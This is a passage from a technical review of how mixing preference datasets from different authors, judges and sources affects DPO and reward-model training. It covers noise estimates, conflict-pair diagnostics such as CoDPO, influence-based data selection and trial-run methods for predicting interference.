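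They did test more authors without a judge. They sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark scores and always chose the response from the higher tier. The gain, averaged across four trained models, rose from 0.4 points with single-author pairs to 1.0 points. However, all of this increase comes from IFEval, and the average gain on the other six benchmarks fell from 0.2 to 0.1. IFEval was also one of the benchmarks they used to rank the nine models, so the chosen responses may just have been much better at following instructions. The experiment therefore only weakly supports the idea that a variety of authors helps by itself.

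These results conflict with those of Geng and colleagues, whose best author pair also matched the OLMo 2 preference data (55.0 against 54.8, with a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model). Curci and colleagues didn't test that author pair, and they trained different models. A fixed author pair can evidently work well or badly, and neither study offers a reliable way to predict which.

### Safety pairs from several authors

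Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, found a much larger effect of authorship in safety. They fine-tuned six language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on helpful and safe example answers, then trained them with DPO on 10,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. They built the preference pairs in seven ways. The table shows the share of 100 harmful requests for which GPT-4o gave the model's response the worst possible safety score.

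| Authors of the two responses | What decides the chosen response | Mean success rate of attacks (%) | Range over six models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trained model | Reward model | 14.3 | 1–29 |
| Eleven models, including GPT-4o | Reward model | 22.2 | 4–39 |
| Six models of similar size | Reward model | 28.3 | 3–45 |
| The dataset's original authors | Human annotators | 25.7 | 4–41 |
| GPT-4o and the trained model | Always GPT-4o's | 53.8 | 30–66 |
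| A larger model and the trained model | Always the larger model's | 54.8 | 33–69 |
| An original author and the trained model | Always the original, human-chosen one | 56.5 | 31–69 |

The first three rows differ in who wrote the responses but use the same method of judging. The models were safest when trained on their own responses in all six cases, although the difference was sometimes only a few points. In the last three rows, a fixed rule also replaces the reward model as the judge, so their much higher rates can't be attributed to authorship alone.

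Wang, Chen and colleagues propose that the models learned to recognize who wrote a response instead of what makes it safe. A linear classifier separated GPT-4o's responses from the trained model's almost perfectly, and the DPO loss on these pairs fell close to zero within a few steps. A model that can tell who wrote each response therefore soon stops learning from the pairs. When the trained model wrote both responses, the classifier's scores overlapped and the loss fell slowly.

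Across all the datasets, attacks succeeded least when the classifier could separate the response pairs moderately well. Pairs that it separated easily gave worse results, and so did pairs that it could barely separate, perhaps because these differed too little in safety.

The researchers couldn't identify the cue. The attack success rate was 51 percent with the pairs that set human-chosen responses against the model's own. It was 49 percent after they matched response lengths, 60 percent after they removed formatting marks, and 53 percent after they matched how relevant the responses were. With 100 test requests, each rate has a standard error of about 5 points, so none of these changes is clearly different from zero.

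The last three rows have another possible explanation. In these datasets, the trained model's own response is always the rejected one, even if it is a refusal. The models had already learned from safe example answers, so some of their responses to harmful prompts were probably refusals. DPO would make those refusals less likely, much as it did in the experiment by Razin and colleagues. When a reward model labels the pairs, the model's own refusal can be the chosen response. The paper describes a version in which a reward model labels the GPT-4o pairs, which would help distinguish the two explanations, but its full table of safety results doesn't include that version.

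The risk may be specific to safety. When Wang, Chen and colleagues used UltraFeedback prompts, average scores on five general benchmarks differed by at most 0.02 (on a scale from 0 to 1) between methods. Mixing responses from different authors can therefore weaken refusals while barely changing scores on general benchmarks.

### Different judges for the same responses

*Tulu 3* provides the cleanest test of whether the choice of judge matters. It used five models to label the responses to the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and trained a model with DPO on each set of labels.

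| Judge | Average of 12 scores | IFEval | AlpacaEval | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.3 | 60.4 | 20.6 | 62.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.2 | 59.0 | 21.5 | 62.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.0 | 59.9 | 20.6 | 62.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 56.9 | 60.1 | 21.4 | 61.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.6 | 58.2 | 18.6 | 62.2 |

The differences are small even on single benchmarks, and the largest is 2.9 points, on AlpacaEval. But all five judges come from two families of language models and may share many biases. The test provides little evidence about the effect of replacing an AI judge with people or changing the judging criteria. Changing the scoring rule did affect the reward model that Cui and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback.

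Geng and colleagues also relabeled their best dataset with GPT-4o instead of always preferring the larger model's response. The two methods gave the same label for 80.5 percent of pairs. Relabeling lowered the average score from 63.4 to 62.9, but individual scores changed more. TruthfulQA rose from 57.7 to 62.4, while competition mathematics fell from 42.6 to 40.6. A small change in the average can hide a gain on one objective and a loss on another, which matters when each source is there to teach a different objective.

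None of these experiments trains on human and AI labels for the same responses. If a developer sends difficult pairs to people and easy ones to an AI model, a comparison of the two sets of labels will also reflect the difference in difficulty. Having people and the AI model label the same random sample of pairs would avoid this problem.

### Results that mix the two causes

Two of the comparisons above changed both who wrote the responses and who judged them, but each study also included a run that partly separates the two. The table shows average gains over the starting model. The two columns use different models and benchmarks, so gains are comparable only within a column.

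| Authors | What decides the chosen response | Geng and colleagues, one model | Curci and colleagues, four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many models | AI judge | +5.8 | +2.5 |
| Many models | Authors' benchmark scores | – | +1.0 |
| Two models | AI judge | +5.7 | – |
| Two models | Size of the author | +6.2 | +0.4 |

With GPT-4o as judge, Geng and colleagues got almost the same result with two small models as with the pool of strong ones. In the other column, the AI judge did 1.5 points better than benchmark scores, but the two pools of models that wrote the responses weren't identical. Neither study tested all four combinations. Whenever a judge picks the weaker model's response, it also makes which model wrote a response a weaker cue, so the judge's benefit may have little to do with more accurate labels.

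Other reported gains are harder to interpret. The *Tulu 3* developers generated new responses and new labels for the prompts of three existing datasets, and models trained on the new versions were better than those trained on the originals. The improvement could come from newer authors, a different judge or both. According to *Olmo 3*, AI-judged pairs and stronger-over-weaker pairs gave complementary gains in its non-reasoning model, but the judged pairs also came from a more diverse pool of authors. UltraMix's gains are also hard to attribute, because Djuhera and colleagues merged datasets that differed in both author and judge.

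The best-supported complementary combination is therefore the equal mix of on-policy and off-policy pairs, which Li and Khashabi tested while keeping the reward model and the number of pairs the same. They didn't test safety, and Wang, Chen and colleagues got their best safety results from on-policy pairs alone. It is still unknown whether the mix that improves chat would also make a model easier to jailbreak.

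## What can dataset statistics reveal before training?

Simple statistics can reveal contradictory labels, opposed length preferences and unusually noisy sources before training. They can also show whether a source's chosen responses tend to do worse on a second criterion, such as correctness. In its main test, this last statistic correctly predicted the outcome on all six datasets, but a simple count of the conflict pairs would have done the same. The test used one dataset at a time, so we don't know whether the statistic predicts interference between pooled sources.

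### Shared prompts and reversed labels

A developer can start by looking for prompts that appear in more than one source. Repeated pairs are easy to find if each pair's two responses are put in a fixed order. A repeated pair with the same label counts twice in training, while two copies with opposite labels push the margin between the responses toward zero. A pair that one source uses for training and another for testing can inflate the pooled model's score and hide interference.

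Exact prompt matching misses most conflicts when sources share few prompts. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) therefore has a language model compare similar HH-RLHF records. The model is meant to report a contradiction only if one label is objectively wrong, and to ignore choices that depend on taste. But one of the example guidelines puts harmlessness above helpfulness, so a helpfulness label that correctly favors the more complete answer could count as an error. The check may therefore treat a difference in objectives as a labeling mistake.

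Labels can reverse even when the responses and the labeling rules stay the same. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) describes an automatic labeler that applies fixed rules to attributes of the prompt and of each response. In the first version of the data, the prompt's attributes could differ between the two responses being compared. When both responses used the same prompt attributes, 65 of 481 pairs received the opposite label, and another 16 no longer had a clear winner. Pooling the two versions would give contradictory labels to about one in seven of the pairs that both versions label.

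### Length and agreement with reward models

Liu and Yan (2026), in *When Scores Conflict with Preferences*, found that the chosen response is longer in 57 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs and 58 percent of TL;DR pairs (OpenAI's comparisons of summaries). At these levels, length is only a weak clue to the label. The average difference in length is also worth computing, because a few very long chosen responses can make chosen responses longer on average even if the chosen response is shorter in most pairs.

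Another check is to score both responses in each pair with a reward model that was not trained on the source, and count how often its ranking matches the label. UltraMix used a similar check. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 cleaning methods, including votes by six public reward models. They trained Llama-3-8B on each cleaned dataset, first with supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses and then with DPO, and scored its answers with a seventh reward model. The table shows average scores, which are comparable only within a column.

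| Treatment of the pairs | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Remove pairs whose label all six models reject | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Remove pairs whose label most of them reject | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Flip the labels that most of them reject | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |

Removing pairs by majority vote scored highest on every dataset, ahead of flipping the same labels. When Yeh and Li read 50 of the flagged HelpSteer2 pairs, many had vague prompts or were just greetings, which flipping the label can't fix. Flipping helped in Skywork-Reward-V2, but that filter also used human-verified labels.

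The second row casts some doubt on the size of these effects. The second treatment removes pairs whose labels all six models reject, which are a subset of the pairs the third treatment removes, where most models reject the label. Yet removing only the clearest errors cut the PKU-SafeRLHF score almost in half, while removing the larger set raised it by a third. Large variation between training runs could explain this, and the results table has no error bars.

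Agreement can be low even when labels are correct. If the reward models favor long answers, they will disagree with many correct labels in a source that favors short ones. The six reward models may also be less independent than they seem, since one of them, ArmoRM, was trained on the merged Preference-700K dataset.

### How noisy are the public datasets?

Published noise estimates vary widely, partly because they measure different things. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used Cleanlab, an open-source library that flags labels that contradict a classifier's predictions.

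| Dataset | Who labeled it | Share of labels flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

The last two figures don't mean that 39 and 48 percent of the labels are wrong. Pan and colleagues count 321,600 examples in HH-RLHF, exactly twice its 160,800 training pairs, so they evidently treated each response as a separate example. The classifier then had to guess, without seeing the alternative, whether a response was chosen, which is often impossible when both are good. Random guessing would contradict about half the labels even if every label were right. The three datasets with low estimates have ratings for individual responses, which a classifier can predict without seeing any other response.

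*Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) gives a noise level of 20 to 30 percent for HH-RLHF, citing *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024). According to Yeh and Li, that work trained several reward models on the dataset and found pairs where they scored the rejected response higher on average. These models learned from the labels they are checking, so they can memorize errors and misjudge unusual but correct labels. Bai and colleagues' 63 percent agreement implies 37 percent disagreement, but some of that is honest difference of opinion.

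Relabeling a random sample is more direct. Zhang and colleagues suggest having experts or a stronger language model relabel 5 percent of the data. For a source with 10,000 pairs, that is 500 pairs, enough to give an estimate of 20 percent a standard error of 1.8 points. *Elephant in the Room* (2024) used GPT-4 to relabel HH-RLHF entries, sampling its answer four times to find ambiguous pairs.

Relabeling can also show why labels disagree. *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (2024) let annotators answer that the rejected response was better or that both were bad. It traces the unreliable labels to six causes, including mistakes, prompts where the choice is a matter of taste, and different criteria for a good answer. Different criteria matter most when sources are mixed. To identify these cases, annotators could judge the sample by both the source's own instructions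 and the standard intended for the pool. A label that is correct only under the source's instructions reflects a different objective.

### More data often didn't help

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, made an early attempt to compare preference datasets with general metrics. They studied HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, Chatbot Arena votes and a 30,000-pair version of PKU-SafeRLHF, using reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They measured three properties:

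- **Scale:** how much accuracy improves as the training set grows.
- **Noise invariance:** how much accuracy survives when they flip a share of the labels at random.
- **Information content:** how different the two responses in a pair are, based on the cosine similarity of their embeddings.

Only the last of these, the similarity between a pair's two responses, can be measured without training a reward model. It was also the least useful, because choosing pairs with dissimilar responses mainly helped the smallest model.

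Larger training sets often failed to improve RewardBench scores and sometimes lowered them. The type of data mattered more than the amount. UltraFeedback was best for chat at every sample size, HH-RLHF for reasoning and PKU-SafeRLHF for safety. Training on 10,000 PKU-SafeRLHF pairs outperformed training on 140,000 from HH-RLHF. On held-out pairs from the same dataset, training on 10 to 25 percent of HH-RLHF was enough to reach 95 percent of the final accuracy, while PKU-SafeRLHF required at least half. These results fit the later experiments with merged datasets, where adding uncurated pairs had little effect.

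Shen and colleagues' results only partly support their claim that all four datasets are extremely noise invariant. After they flipped 30 percent of the labels, Llama-2-7B kept 94.6 percent of its accuracy on the arena votes, 93.3 percent on UltraFeedback, 84.9 percent on PKU-SafeRLHF and 78.9 percent on HH-RLHF. These percentages understate how much the models lost, because guessing alone gives 50 percent accuracy. If the HH-RLHF model had started at 70 percent accuracy, it would have ended at about 55 percent, not far above chance.

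Noise that does little harm in one source can still change the result of pooling. Suppose source A prefers response y₁ to y₂ with probability 0.9. Flipping 30 percent of the labels reduces this to 0.66, so a model trained on A alone still ranks y₁ first. If A is pooled equally with source B, which prefers y₁ with probability 0.2, the pooled probability is 0.55 with A's clean labels but 0.43 with its noisy ones, so the noise moves y₂ into first place. Testing A alone for noise invariance would not reveal this reversal.

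### Conflict pairs and the diagnostic

Liu and Yan ask a narrower question: when a model learns from preference pairs, will it get worse on a second criterion? The criterion must give each response its own score. From that score they define a cost c, which is higher for worse responses. It could be the response's length, or 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. For each pair, the cost gap is

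Δc = c(x, y⁺) − c(x, y⁻)

Conflict pairs have a positive gap, and all other pairs are matching pairs. Training on conflict pairs tends to raise the model's expected cost, and training on matching pairs tends to lower it. The net change is called constraint drift.

To first order, one DPO step on a pair changes the expected cost by about

ΔC ≈ η · β · σ(−m) · Δc · I

where η is the learning rate and m is the pair's margin. The factor I is how much the model's expected cost changes, per unit of cost gap, when it learns the pair. At the start of training, σ(−m) is 0.5 for every pair. Liu and Yan then assume that I is about the same for conflict and matching pairs. Everything except the cost gaps cancels, leaving the ratio

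R = (total cost reduction over matching pairs) / (total cost increase over conflict pairs) = (1 − p) · mean|Δc| over matching pairs / (p · mean Δc over conflict pairs)

where p is the share of conflict pairs. A value below 1 predicts that the cost will rise. At 1 or above, the data should correct themselves.

For example, a dataset might have 60 conflict pairs with a mean gap of 50 characters and 40 matching pairs with a mean gap of 90. The gaps total 3,000 characters for the conflict pairs and 3,600 for the matching pairs, so R is 1.2 and the data are self-correcting, even though most pairs conflict. If the matching pairs had a mean gap of 60, their total would be 2,400 and R would be 0.8, which predicts drift.

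Comparing average costs is an even simpler way to get the same result, because R is below 1 exactly when chosen responses have a higher average cost than rejected ones. Chosen responses are 6 characters shorter on average in the first case and 6 characters longer in the second. This comparison needs only the scores, but a gradient cosine would measure part of what the assumption about I leaves out.

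### Results on six datasets

Liu and Yan trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO on six datasets. GSM8K contains grade-school math problems, and ARC science questions. Math-Calc is a version of GSM8K that favors answers with more calculations. They varied the average weight on conflict pairs from 0, which removes the pairs, to 1, which is ordinary DPO. The last column gives the estimated weight at which drift disappears.

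| Dataset | Preference | Criterion | Conflict pairs | R | Drift with ordinary DPO | Weight with no drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | Helpfulness | Length | 57% | 0.71 | +20 characters | 0.76 |
| GSM8K | Detail of explanation | Correctness | 71% | 0.40 | +0.059 | 0.27 |
| ARC | Reward-model score | Correctness | 58% | 0.72 | +0.019 | 0.61 |
| Math-Calc | Density of calculation | Correctness | 56% | 0.80 | +0.026 | 0.50 |
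| TL;DR | Human preference | Length | 58% | 0.59 | +1.0 character | 0.43 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness | Safety | 2.5% | 1 or more | −0.003 | – |

The five datasets with R between 0.40 and 0.80 all drifted toward higher cost, but PKU-SafeRLHF didn't. On those five, the cost rose steadily with the weight on conflict pairs, and removing those pairs entirely brought it below its starting level.

But removing every conflict pair also eliminated most of the preference learning. Liu and Yan measure preference learning by P(chosen), the probability that the model picks the chosen response over the rejected one. On HelpSteer2, GSM8K, ARC and Math-Calc, training without conflict pairs raised P(chosen) by only 7 to 41 percent as much as ordinary DPO did. On TL;DR, P(chosen) ended below its starting value.

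Some of this loss comes from the measurement itself, since P(chosen) includes pairs the model never trained on. The loss may also be desirable. In GSM8K, the chosen answer is wrong in 71 percent of pairs, so part of what the filtered model failed to learn was a preference for detailed wrong answers.

### How CoDPO sets the weights

Conflict-aware DPO (CoDPO), the method that Liu and Yan propose, keeps most mild conflict pairs and reduces the influence of severe ones. Matching pairs keep a weight of 1. A conflict pair whose scores differ by |Δs| gets the weight

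w = exp( −(|Δs|/τ)⁸ )

The weight is 0.996 when the difference is half of τ, 0.37 when it equals τ, and nearly zero at 1.5 times τ. The algorithm sets τ so that the average weight of the conflict pairs equals R. If R is at least 1, every pair keeps full weight, so the method is ordinary DPO.

Fixed weights can't stay balanced, because margins grow at different rates during training. On HelpSteer2, recalculating R with the current margins lowered it from 0.71 to 0.60 over the course of ordinary DPO. CoDPO therefore also shifts each pair's margin in proportion to its cost gap:

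L = −w · log σ(m + βλΔc)

A conflict pair then looks partly learned already, which shrinks its update, and a matching pair gets a larger one. The shift strength λ has an upper limit that would cancel drift to first order before any reweighting:

λ_max = 2 · mean(Δc) / (β · mean(Δc²))

In the example with R = 0.8, the mean gap is 6 and the mean squared gap is 2,940. With β = 0.1, λ_max is 0.041. At the start of training, setting λ to λ_max changes the update weights from 0.5 to 0.449 for conflict pairs and 0.561 for matching pairs. This makes the two totals, 60 × 0.449 × 50 and 40 × 0.561 × 60, equal at about 1,347. CoDPO starts λ at a tenth of λ_max, checks the expected cost every 500 steps, and raises λ by another tenth of λ_max whenever the cost has risen.

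Compared with ordinary DPO, CoDPO reduced drift by 68 percent on HelpSteer2, 36 percent on GSM8K, 16 percent on ARC and 7 percent on Math-Calc. Weights based on R were too high on four of the five datasets that drifted, since drift disappeared at a weight below R. P(chosen) was higher than with ordinary DPO on all four datasets, for example 0.640 instead of 0.566 on HelpSteer2. This is surprising because CoDPO reduces the weight on over half the pairs. In the experiment that varied the weights, an average conflict weight of 0.7, almost the same as R, gave a P(chosen) of only 0.560. The margin shift seems too weak to explain the difference, since it reduced drift by only another 1.3 characters.

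### Two values for the same drift

Ordinary DPO on HelpSteer2 has a drift of +20 characters in the experiment that varied the weights, but +59 in the comparison of methods. The other three datasets in that comparison show the same discrepancy, even though P(chosen) after training is identical in both experiments. The main text doesn't explain why.

Liu and Yan calculate expected cost by weighting the costs of the two responses in each training pair by the model's probability of picking each one. If training raised P(chosen) equally on every pair, drift in expected cost would equal that increase times the mean cost gap, chosen minus rejected. When responses are scored only as right or wrong, the mean gap is the share of conflict pairs minus the share of matching pairs.

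| Dataset | Increase in P(chosen) | Drift if all pairs changed equally | Drift when varying weights | Drift when comparing methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.102 | 0.043 | 0.059 | 0.129 |
| ARC | 0.093 | 0.015 | 0.019 | 0.055 |
| Math-Calc | 0.232 | 0.028 | 0.026 | 0.071 |

The smaller values fit much better. The larger GSM8K value exceeds the total increase in P(chosen), which could only happen if training made the model less likely to pick the chosen response on matching pairs. The identical P(chosen) values suggest that both experiments used the same trained models but calculated drift differently. Until someone explains the difference, CoDPO's percentage reductions are uncertain, because they all use the larger values as the baseline.

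### How strong is the evidence for the diagnostic?

The same calculation shows a weakness in the test. The diagnostic depends on the mean cost gap, and the measured drift uses the cost gaps of the same training pairs, so the two will agree almost automatically as long as DPO raises P(chosen) fairly evenly. A drift of +20 characters means that the model shifted toward the longer of two existing responses. Its new responses might have changed by more or less than that, so the result doesn't show that the model's own answers became longer or less accurate.

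The results on the six datasets also don't show whether R predicts drift better than a simple count of conflict pairs. All five datasets with drift have more than 50 percent conflict pairs, and PKU-SafeRLHF has 2.5 percent, so predicting drift whenever most pairs conflict gives the same six predictions. PKU-SafeRLHF is the only negative case, and it is an easy one because it has so few conflict pairs. On the three correctness datasets, R is the number of matching pairs divided by the number of conflict pairs, apart from rounding. A convincing test would need a dataset like the one in the first example, where most pairs conflict but R is above 1.

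R seems to predict the direction of drift better than the amount. Liu and Yan trained four models on HelpSteer2, with the same R for each. All four drifted toward longer responses, by 18 to 92 characters. The diagnostic also needs a criterion chosen in advance, so checking length won't reveal that a source weakens refusals.

### Scoring one source with another's reward model

An untested extension of the diagnostic to two preference sources could use a reward model trained on source A as the criterion. A developer would score the pairs in source B with this model and count a pair as a conflict if the response that B rejected gets the higher reward.

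Suppose B has 10,000 pairs. A's reward model agrees with 5,500 of the labels, with a mean reward difference of 0.8, and disagrees with 4,500, with a mean difference of 1.2. The differences total 4,400 and 5,400, so R is 0.81. This would predict that training on B lowers A's reward, even though the reward model agrees with most of B's labels.

The closest published method is in *Understanding Conflicts in Multi-Objective Alignment through Reward Consistency*, where Xu, Tong and colleagues use reward models to estimate which examples conflict across objectives. They prove that an example reduces conflict if and only if it meets their consistency criterion.

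The calculation should use only B's pairs, because in a pool, A's pairs would mostly count as matching and could bring R above 1. An R above 1 would predict that the pooled model earns a higher reward than the starting model, but B could still make it worse than a specialist trained on A. Researchers could test the extension by calculating R for many pairs of sources and comparing it with the interference measured under equal exposure. To avoid the circularity in the original test, they would need to test the models on held-out pairs and newly written responses.

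A's reward model may also be unreliable on B's responses, as the transfer experiments by Le and colleagues suggest. Some of the apparent conflict would then be reward model error, and a few misranked pairs with large reward differences could dominate the totals.

R can depend on which source supplies the criterion. PKU-SafeRLHF has an R of at least 1, which predicts that helpfulness training won't make the model less safe. The sequential runs by Bhandari and colleagues fit that prediction, but harmlessness training made the model less accurate on the helpfulness pairs. Predicting that loss of accuracy would require a separate R, calculated on the harmlessness pairs with helpfulness as the criterion.

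## Can gradients or small trial runs predict a bad combination?

Model-based tests can find many harmful preference pairs, but no study has shown that they reliably predict which preference sources will interfere. In the most encouraging result, weights learned for individual pairs with a small reward model also improved reward models up to 14 times as large. Most other evidence comes from vision models, supervised fine-tuning or pretraining, and in several of those studies the best combination changed with model size or training settings.

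### Taking one step and undoing it

The first-order rule estimates how a step on source B changes A's loss, but a developer can also measure the change directly. This means saving the model, taking one training step on B, measuring the loss on a batch from A, and restoring the saved model. Fifty, Amid and colleagues (2021), in *Efficiently Identifying Task Groupings for Multi-Task Learning*, used this lookahead test to decide which vision tasks to train together. They trained one model on all the tasks and regularly computed

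Z(B→A) = 1 − (A's loss after the step on B) / (A's loss before it)

If a trial step on B raises A's loss from 0.600 to 0.603, Z is −0.005, and the negative value means the step harmed A. Z was averaged over the whole run. Unlike a gradient cosine, Z includes the effect of curvature and can differ between B's effect on A and A's effect on B. If the trial step uses Adam, Z also reflects the optimizer, but the developer then has to restore Adam's running averages as well as the weights. Small batches still make each measurement noisy.

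With ten sources, lookahead takes about 1.4 times as much compute as an ordinary pooled run if it measures every ten steps. Each round of measurement adds a gradient computation and ten forward passes, equivalent to about 4.3 ordinary steps. These figures assume that every batch contains pairs from all ten sources and that a backward pass takes twice as much compute as a forward pass. Fifty and colleagues found that measuring every ten steps produced groups as good as those from measuring at every step.

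On nine attributes of celebrity photographs, lookahead found better groups than a method that trains a model on every pair of tasks, and it was 22 times as fast. On five tasks with indoor scenes, models trained on its groups had a test loss 10.0 percent lower than one model trained on all five. However, training every task separately came within 1.5 percent of that result, so most of the gain came from using more than one network. Grouping the tasks by gradient cosine did as well as lookahead but took 140 more GPU-hours.

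Fifty and colleagues also used lookahead to pick one training partner for each attribute. The chosen partners improved accuracy by an average of 1.8 percent over a random choice, compared with 2.9 percent for the best possible partners. The gains from the chosen and the best partners had a correlation of 0.93, but this drops to 0.63 without a single attribute that had a gain of 8.4 percent. For another attribute, lookahead picked the worst partner available.

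### Do the relationships hold in another setup?

Groups chosen by lookahead in one training run may not suit a different run. Fifty and colleagues trained models on all 511 combinations of the nine attributes under three settings: the original, half the batch size, and twice the learning rate. In the original setting, the groups that had been best with half the batch size were 0.3 to 1.9 percent less accurate than the best groups for that setting. Those chosen with twice the learning rate were 1.2 to 3.2 percent less accurate.

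Model size had a larger effect in Standley, Zamir and colleagues (2019), *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?* They trained every combination of five vision tasks in two networks, one with about 4 million parameters and one with 16.5 million. The 20 effects of one task on another had a correlation of only 0.08 between the two networks. For example, adding object labeling made edge detection 35 percent worse in the small network and 28 percent better in the large one.

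With only 20 effects, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.5. The single-task networks were also half the size of the joint ones, so some of the apparent benefit of joint training may come from extra capacity. Still, the results give no reason to trust a small network's pairwise effects. Cutting the data hurt the prediction less than shrinking the network did. When the large network trained on 5 percent of the data, its pairwise effects had a correlation of 0.56 with those from the full data.

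Standley and colleagues also found no correlation between how well two tasks train together and how well a model trained on one adapts to the other. Training on one preference source and evaluating on another, as Le and colleagues did, may therefore be a poor way to predict what happens when the sources are pooled.

Ayman, Mukhopadhyay and Laszka (2026), in *Ensemble Prediction of Task Affinity for Efficient Multi-Task Learning*, correct gradient-based scores using results from real training runs. They train models on a limited number of task groups, measure the gains, and fit predictors to the errors in the original scores. One could apply the same correction to preference sources, but it would also require some real training runs.

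### Scoring individual pairs by their influence

Lookahead evaluates a batch from a source, whereas influence estimation scores each example separately. Influence estimation compares the example's gradient with the gradient of the loss on a small target set, which here would come from source A. A developer could use these scores to drop the harmful part of source B and keep the rest.

*LESS* made this practical for supervised fine-tuning in 2024. It works as follows:

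1. Train a model with LoRA on a random 5 percent of the data for four passes, saving a checkpoint after each.
2. At each checkpoint, compute the Adam update that each candidate example would cause, and compress it to 8,192 numbers.
3. Compress the gradients of a few target examples in the same way.
4. Score each candidate by its cosine with the target gradient, summed over the checkpoints, and keep the top 5 percent.

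The compression multiplies each gradient by a matrix of random +1s and −1s, which approximately preserves the dot products between gradients. Cosines work better than raw dot products because short answers have larger gradients and would otherwise dominate the selection. Computing the gradients for about 270,000 examples took 48 hours on one A100 GPU, but scoring them against a new target took less than a minute.

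With Llama-2-7B, training on the selected examples beat training on a random 5 percent by 2.6 to 3.7 points on three benchmarks. It beat training on the full dataset on only one of the three, a multilingual question-answering test, where it scored 56.2 against 54.0. The other two results don't suggest that the discarded data was harmful.

A later retest, *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, found that gradient similarity predicted the loss on the target examples well but benchmark scores less reliably. When Llama-2-7B was trained on the 500 examples closest to each target, selecting them by text embeddings gave better scores than LESS on four of five tasks, despite a much higher loss. Random subsets often matched or beat the selection methods, especially when the subsets were large. Since interference means a lower score, a method that mainly predicts loss can miss interference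 or predict it where there is none.

### Influence functions on preference data

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, scored the pairs used to train a reward model. The influence of pair i on the loss over a target set is

I(i) = −∇L_targetᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_i

where ∇ℓ_i is the pair's gradient, ∇L_target is the target set's gradient, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A positive value means that giving the pair more weight would raise the target loss. The inverse of H discounts directions in which the training loss curves sharply, because the rest of the data holds the parameters in place there.

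Even with LoRA, each gradient had 42 million entries and took up 160 megabytes. The researchers shuffled the entries, multiplied them by random factors and summed them within equal bins, which left about 65,000 numbers, or 256 kilobytes. This cuts storage for 100,000 pairs from 16 terabytes to about 26 gigabytes. Compressing the gradients for that many pairs took 11.1 hours, and computing the influence scores took another 92 seconds.

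At that speed, scoring ten sources of 10,000 pairs each against ten targets of 1,000 pairs each would take about 12 hours, not counting the time to train the reward model. The gradients of the training pairs can be reused, so each additional target adds only a few minutes.

To test the method, Min and colleagues took 15,000 helpfulness pairs from HH-RLHF and flipped 6.6 percent of the labels to favor longer responses. When the target set contained concise but helpful answers, the method scored a flipped pair as more harmful than an unflipped one 80 percent of the time, where chance is 50. The figure was 71 percent when they flipped labels to favor flattering responses. In a check of the dataset's original labels, human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 pairs scored most harmful to be mislabeled, compared with 13 of 100 random pairs.

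The success rate was only 62 percent when the target pairs came from HelpSteer2 instead of HH-RLHF. This result is the most relevant to pooling, because predicting interference always means scoring one source against another source's target pairs.

Detecting a difference in labeling criteria was easier when the responses came from a single dataset. In a simulation, an expert and a non-expert labeled HelpSteer2 pairs but weighted qualities such as correctness and verbosity differently. The researchers used 432 expert labels to find which of the non-expert's 8,218 labels were harmful, then adjusted the non-expert's criteria. Agreement between the two rose by 15.8 percent.

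A high influence score doesn't necessarily make a pair good for training. In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) split 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs into thirds by influence and continued DPO on each third. The middle third worked best. The lowest third did harm, as expected. The highest third lowered the loss on new pairs at first but later raised it, because the model enlarged the margins of a few pairs at the expense of many others.

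Exact influence scores for those 5,000 pairs took almost ten hours on an H100 GPU, even for a model with 1 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues found a substitute that takes five minutes. It combines a pair's current margin with the difference between the pair's losses under the current model and a second model trained on the target set. Depending on the model and checkpoint, 70 to 78 percent of the pairs it selected were the same as those selected using exact scores. The five minutes don't include training the second model. If the target is source A, though, that model is A's specialist, which a developer needs anyway to measure interference.

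They also conclude that a pair can help one model and harm another. In LESS, however, examples chosen with Llama-2-7B worked about as well for Mistral-7B as examples chosen with Mistral itself, so it is unclear how often scores need recomputing.

All these scores treat effects as additive, so two copies of the same useful pair both receive full credit, even though the second adds little. For the same reason, influence scores can't predict cases like the one Corrado and colleagues found, where adding safety data changed how chat and coding data interacted.

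### Training small models on many mixtures

Trial runs can capture these interactions, but the number of runs needed grows quickly. The table gives this number for ten sources, with one mixture and one random seed for each combination.

| Trial runs | Number for ten sources |
|---|---|
| Each source alone | 10 |
| The full pool, and the pool without each source in turn | 11 |
| Each source alone and every pair of sources | 55 |
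| Every combination | 1,023 |

Standley and colleagues tried two ways to avoid training every combination. They predicted the results of larger groups by averaging the results of pairs, and the groupings they chose this way were nearly as good as those from an exhaustive search. With only five tasks, this still required training more than half of the networks. They also tried stopping each run after a fifth of the data. The loss at that point correlated with the final loss at 0.49, and the groupings chosen from it were usually competitive but worse than the best ones.

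A regression can also predict the effect of mixture weights that no one has tried. A simple form for the score on A's objective is

S_A(w) = Σ_i a_i w_i + Σ_{i<j} b_ij w_i w_j

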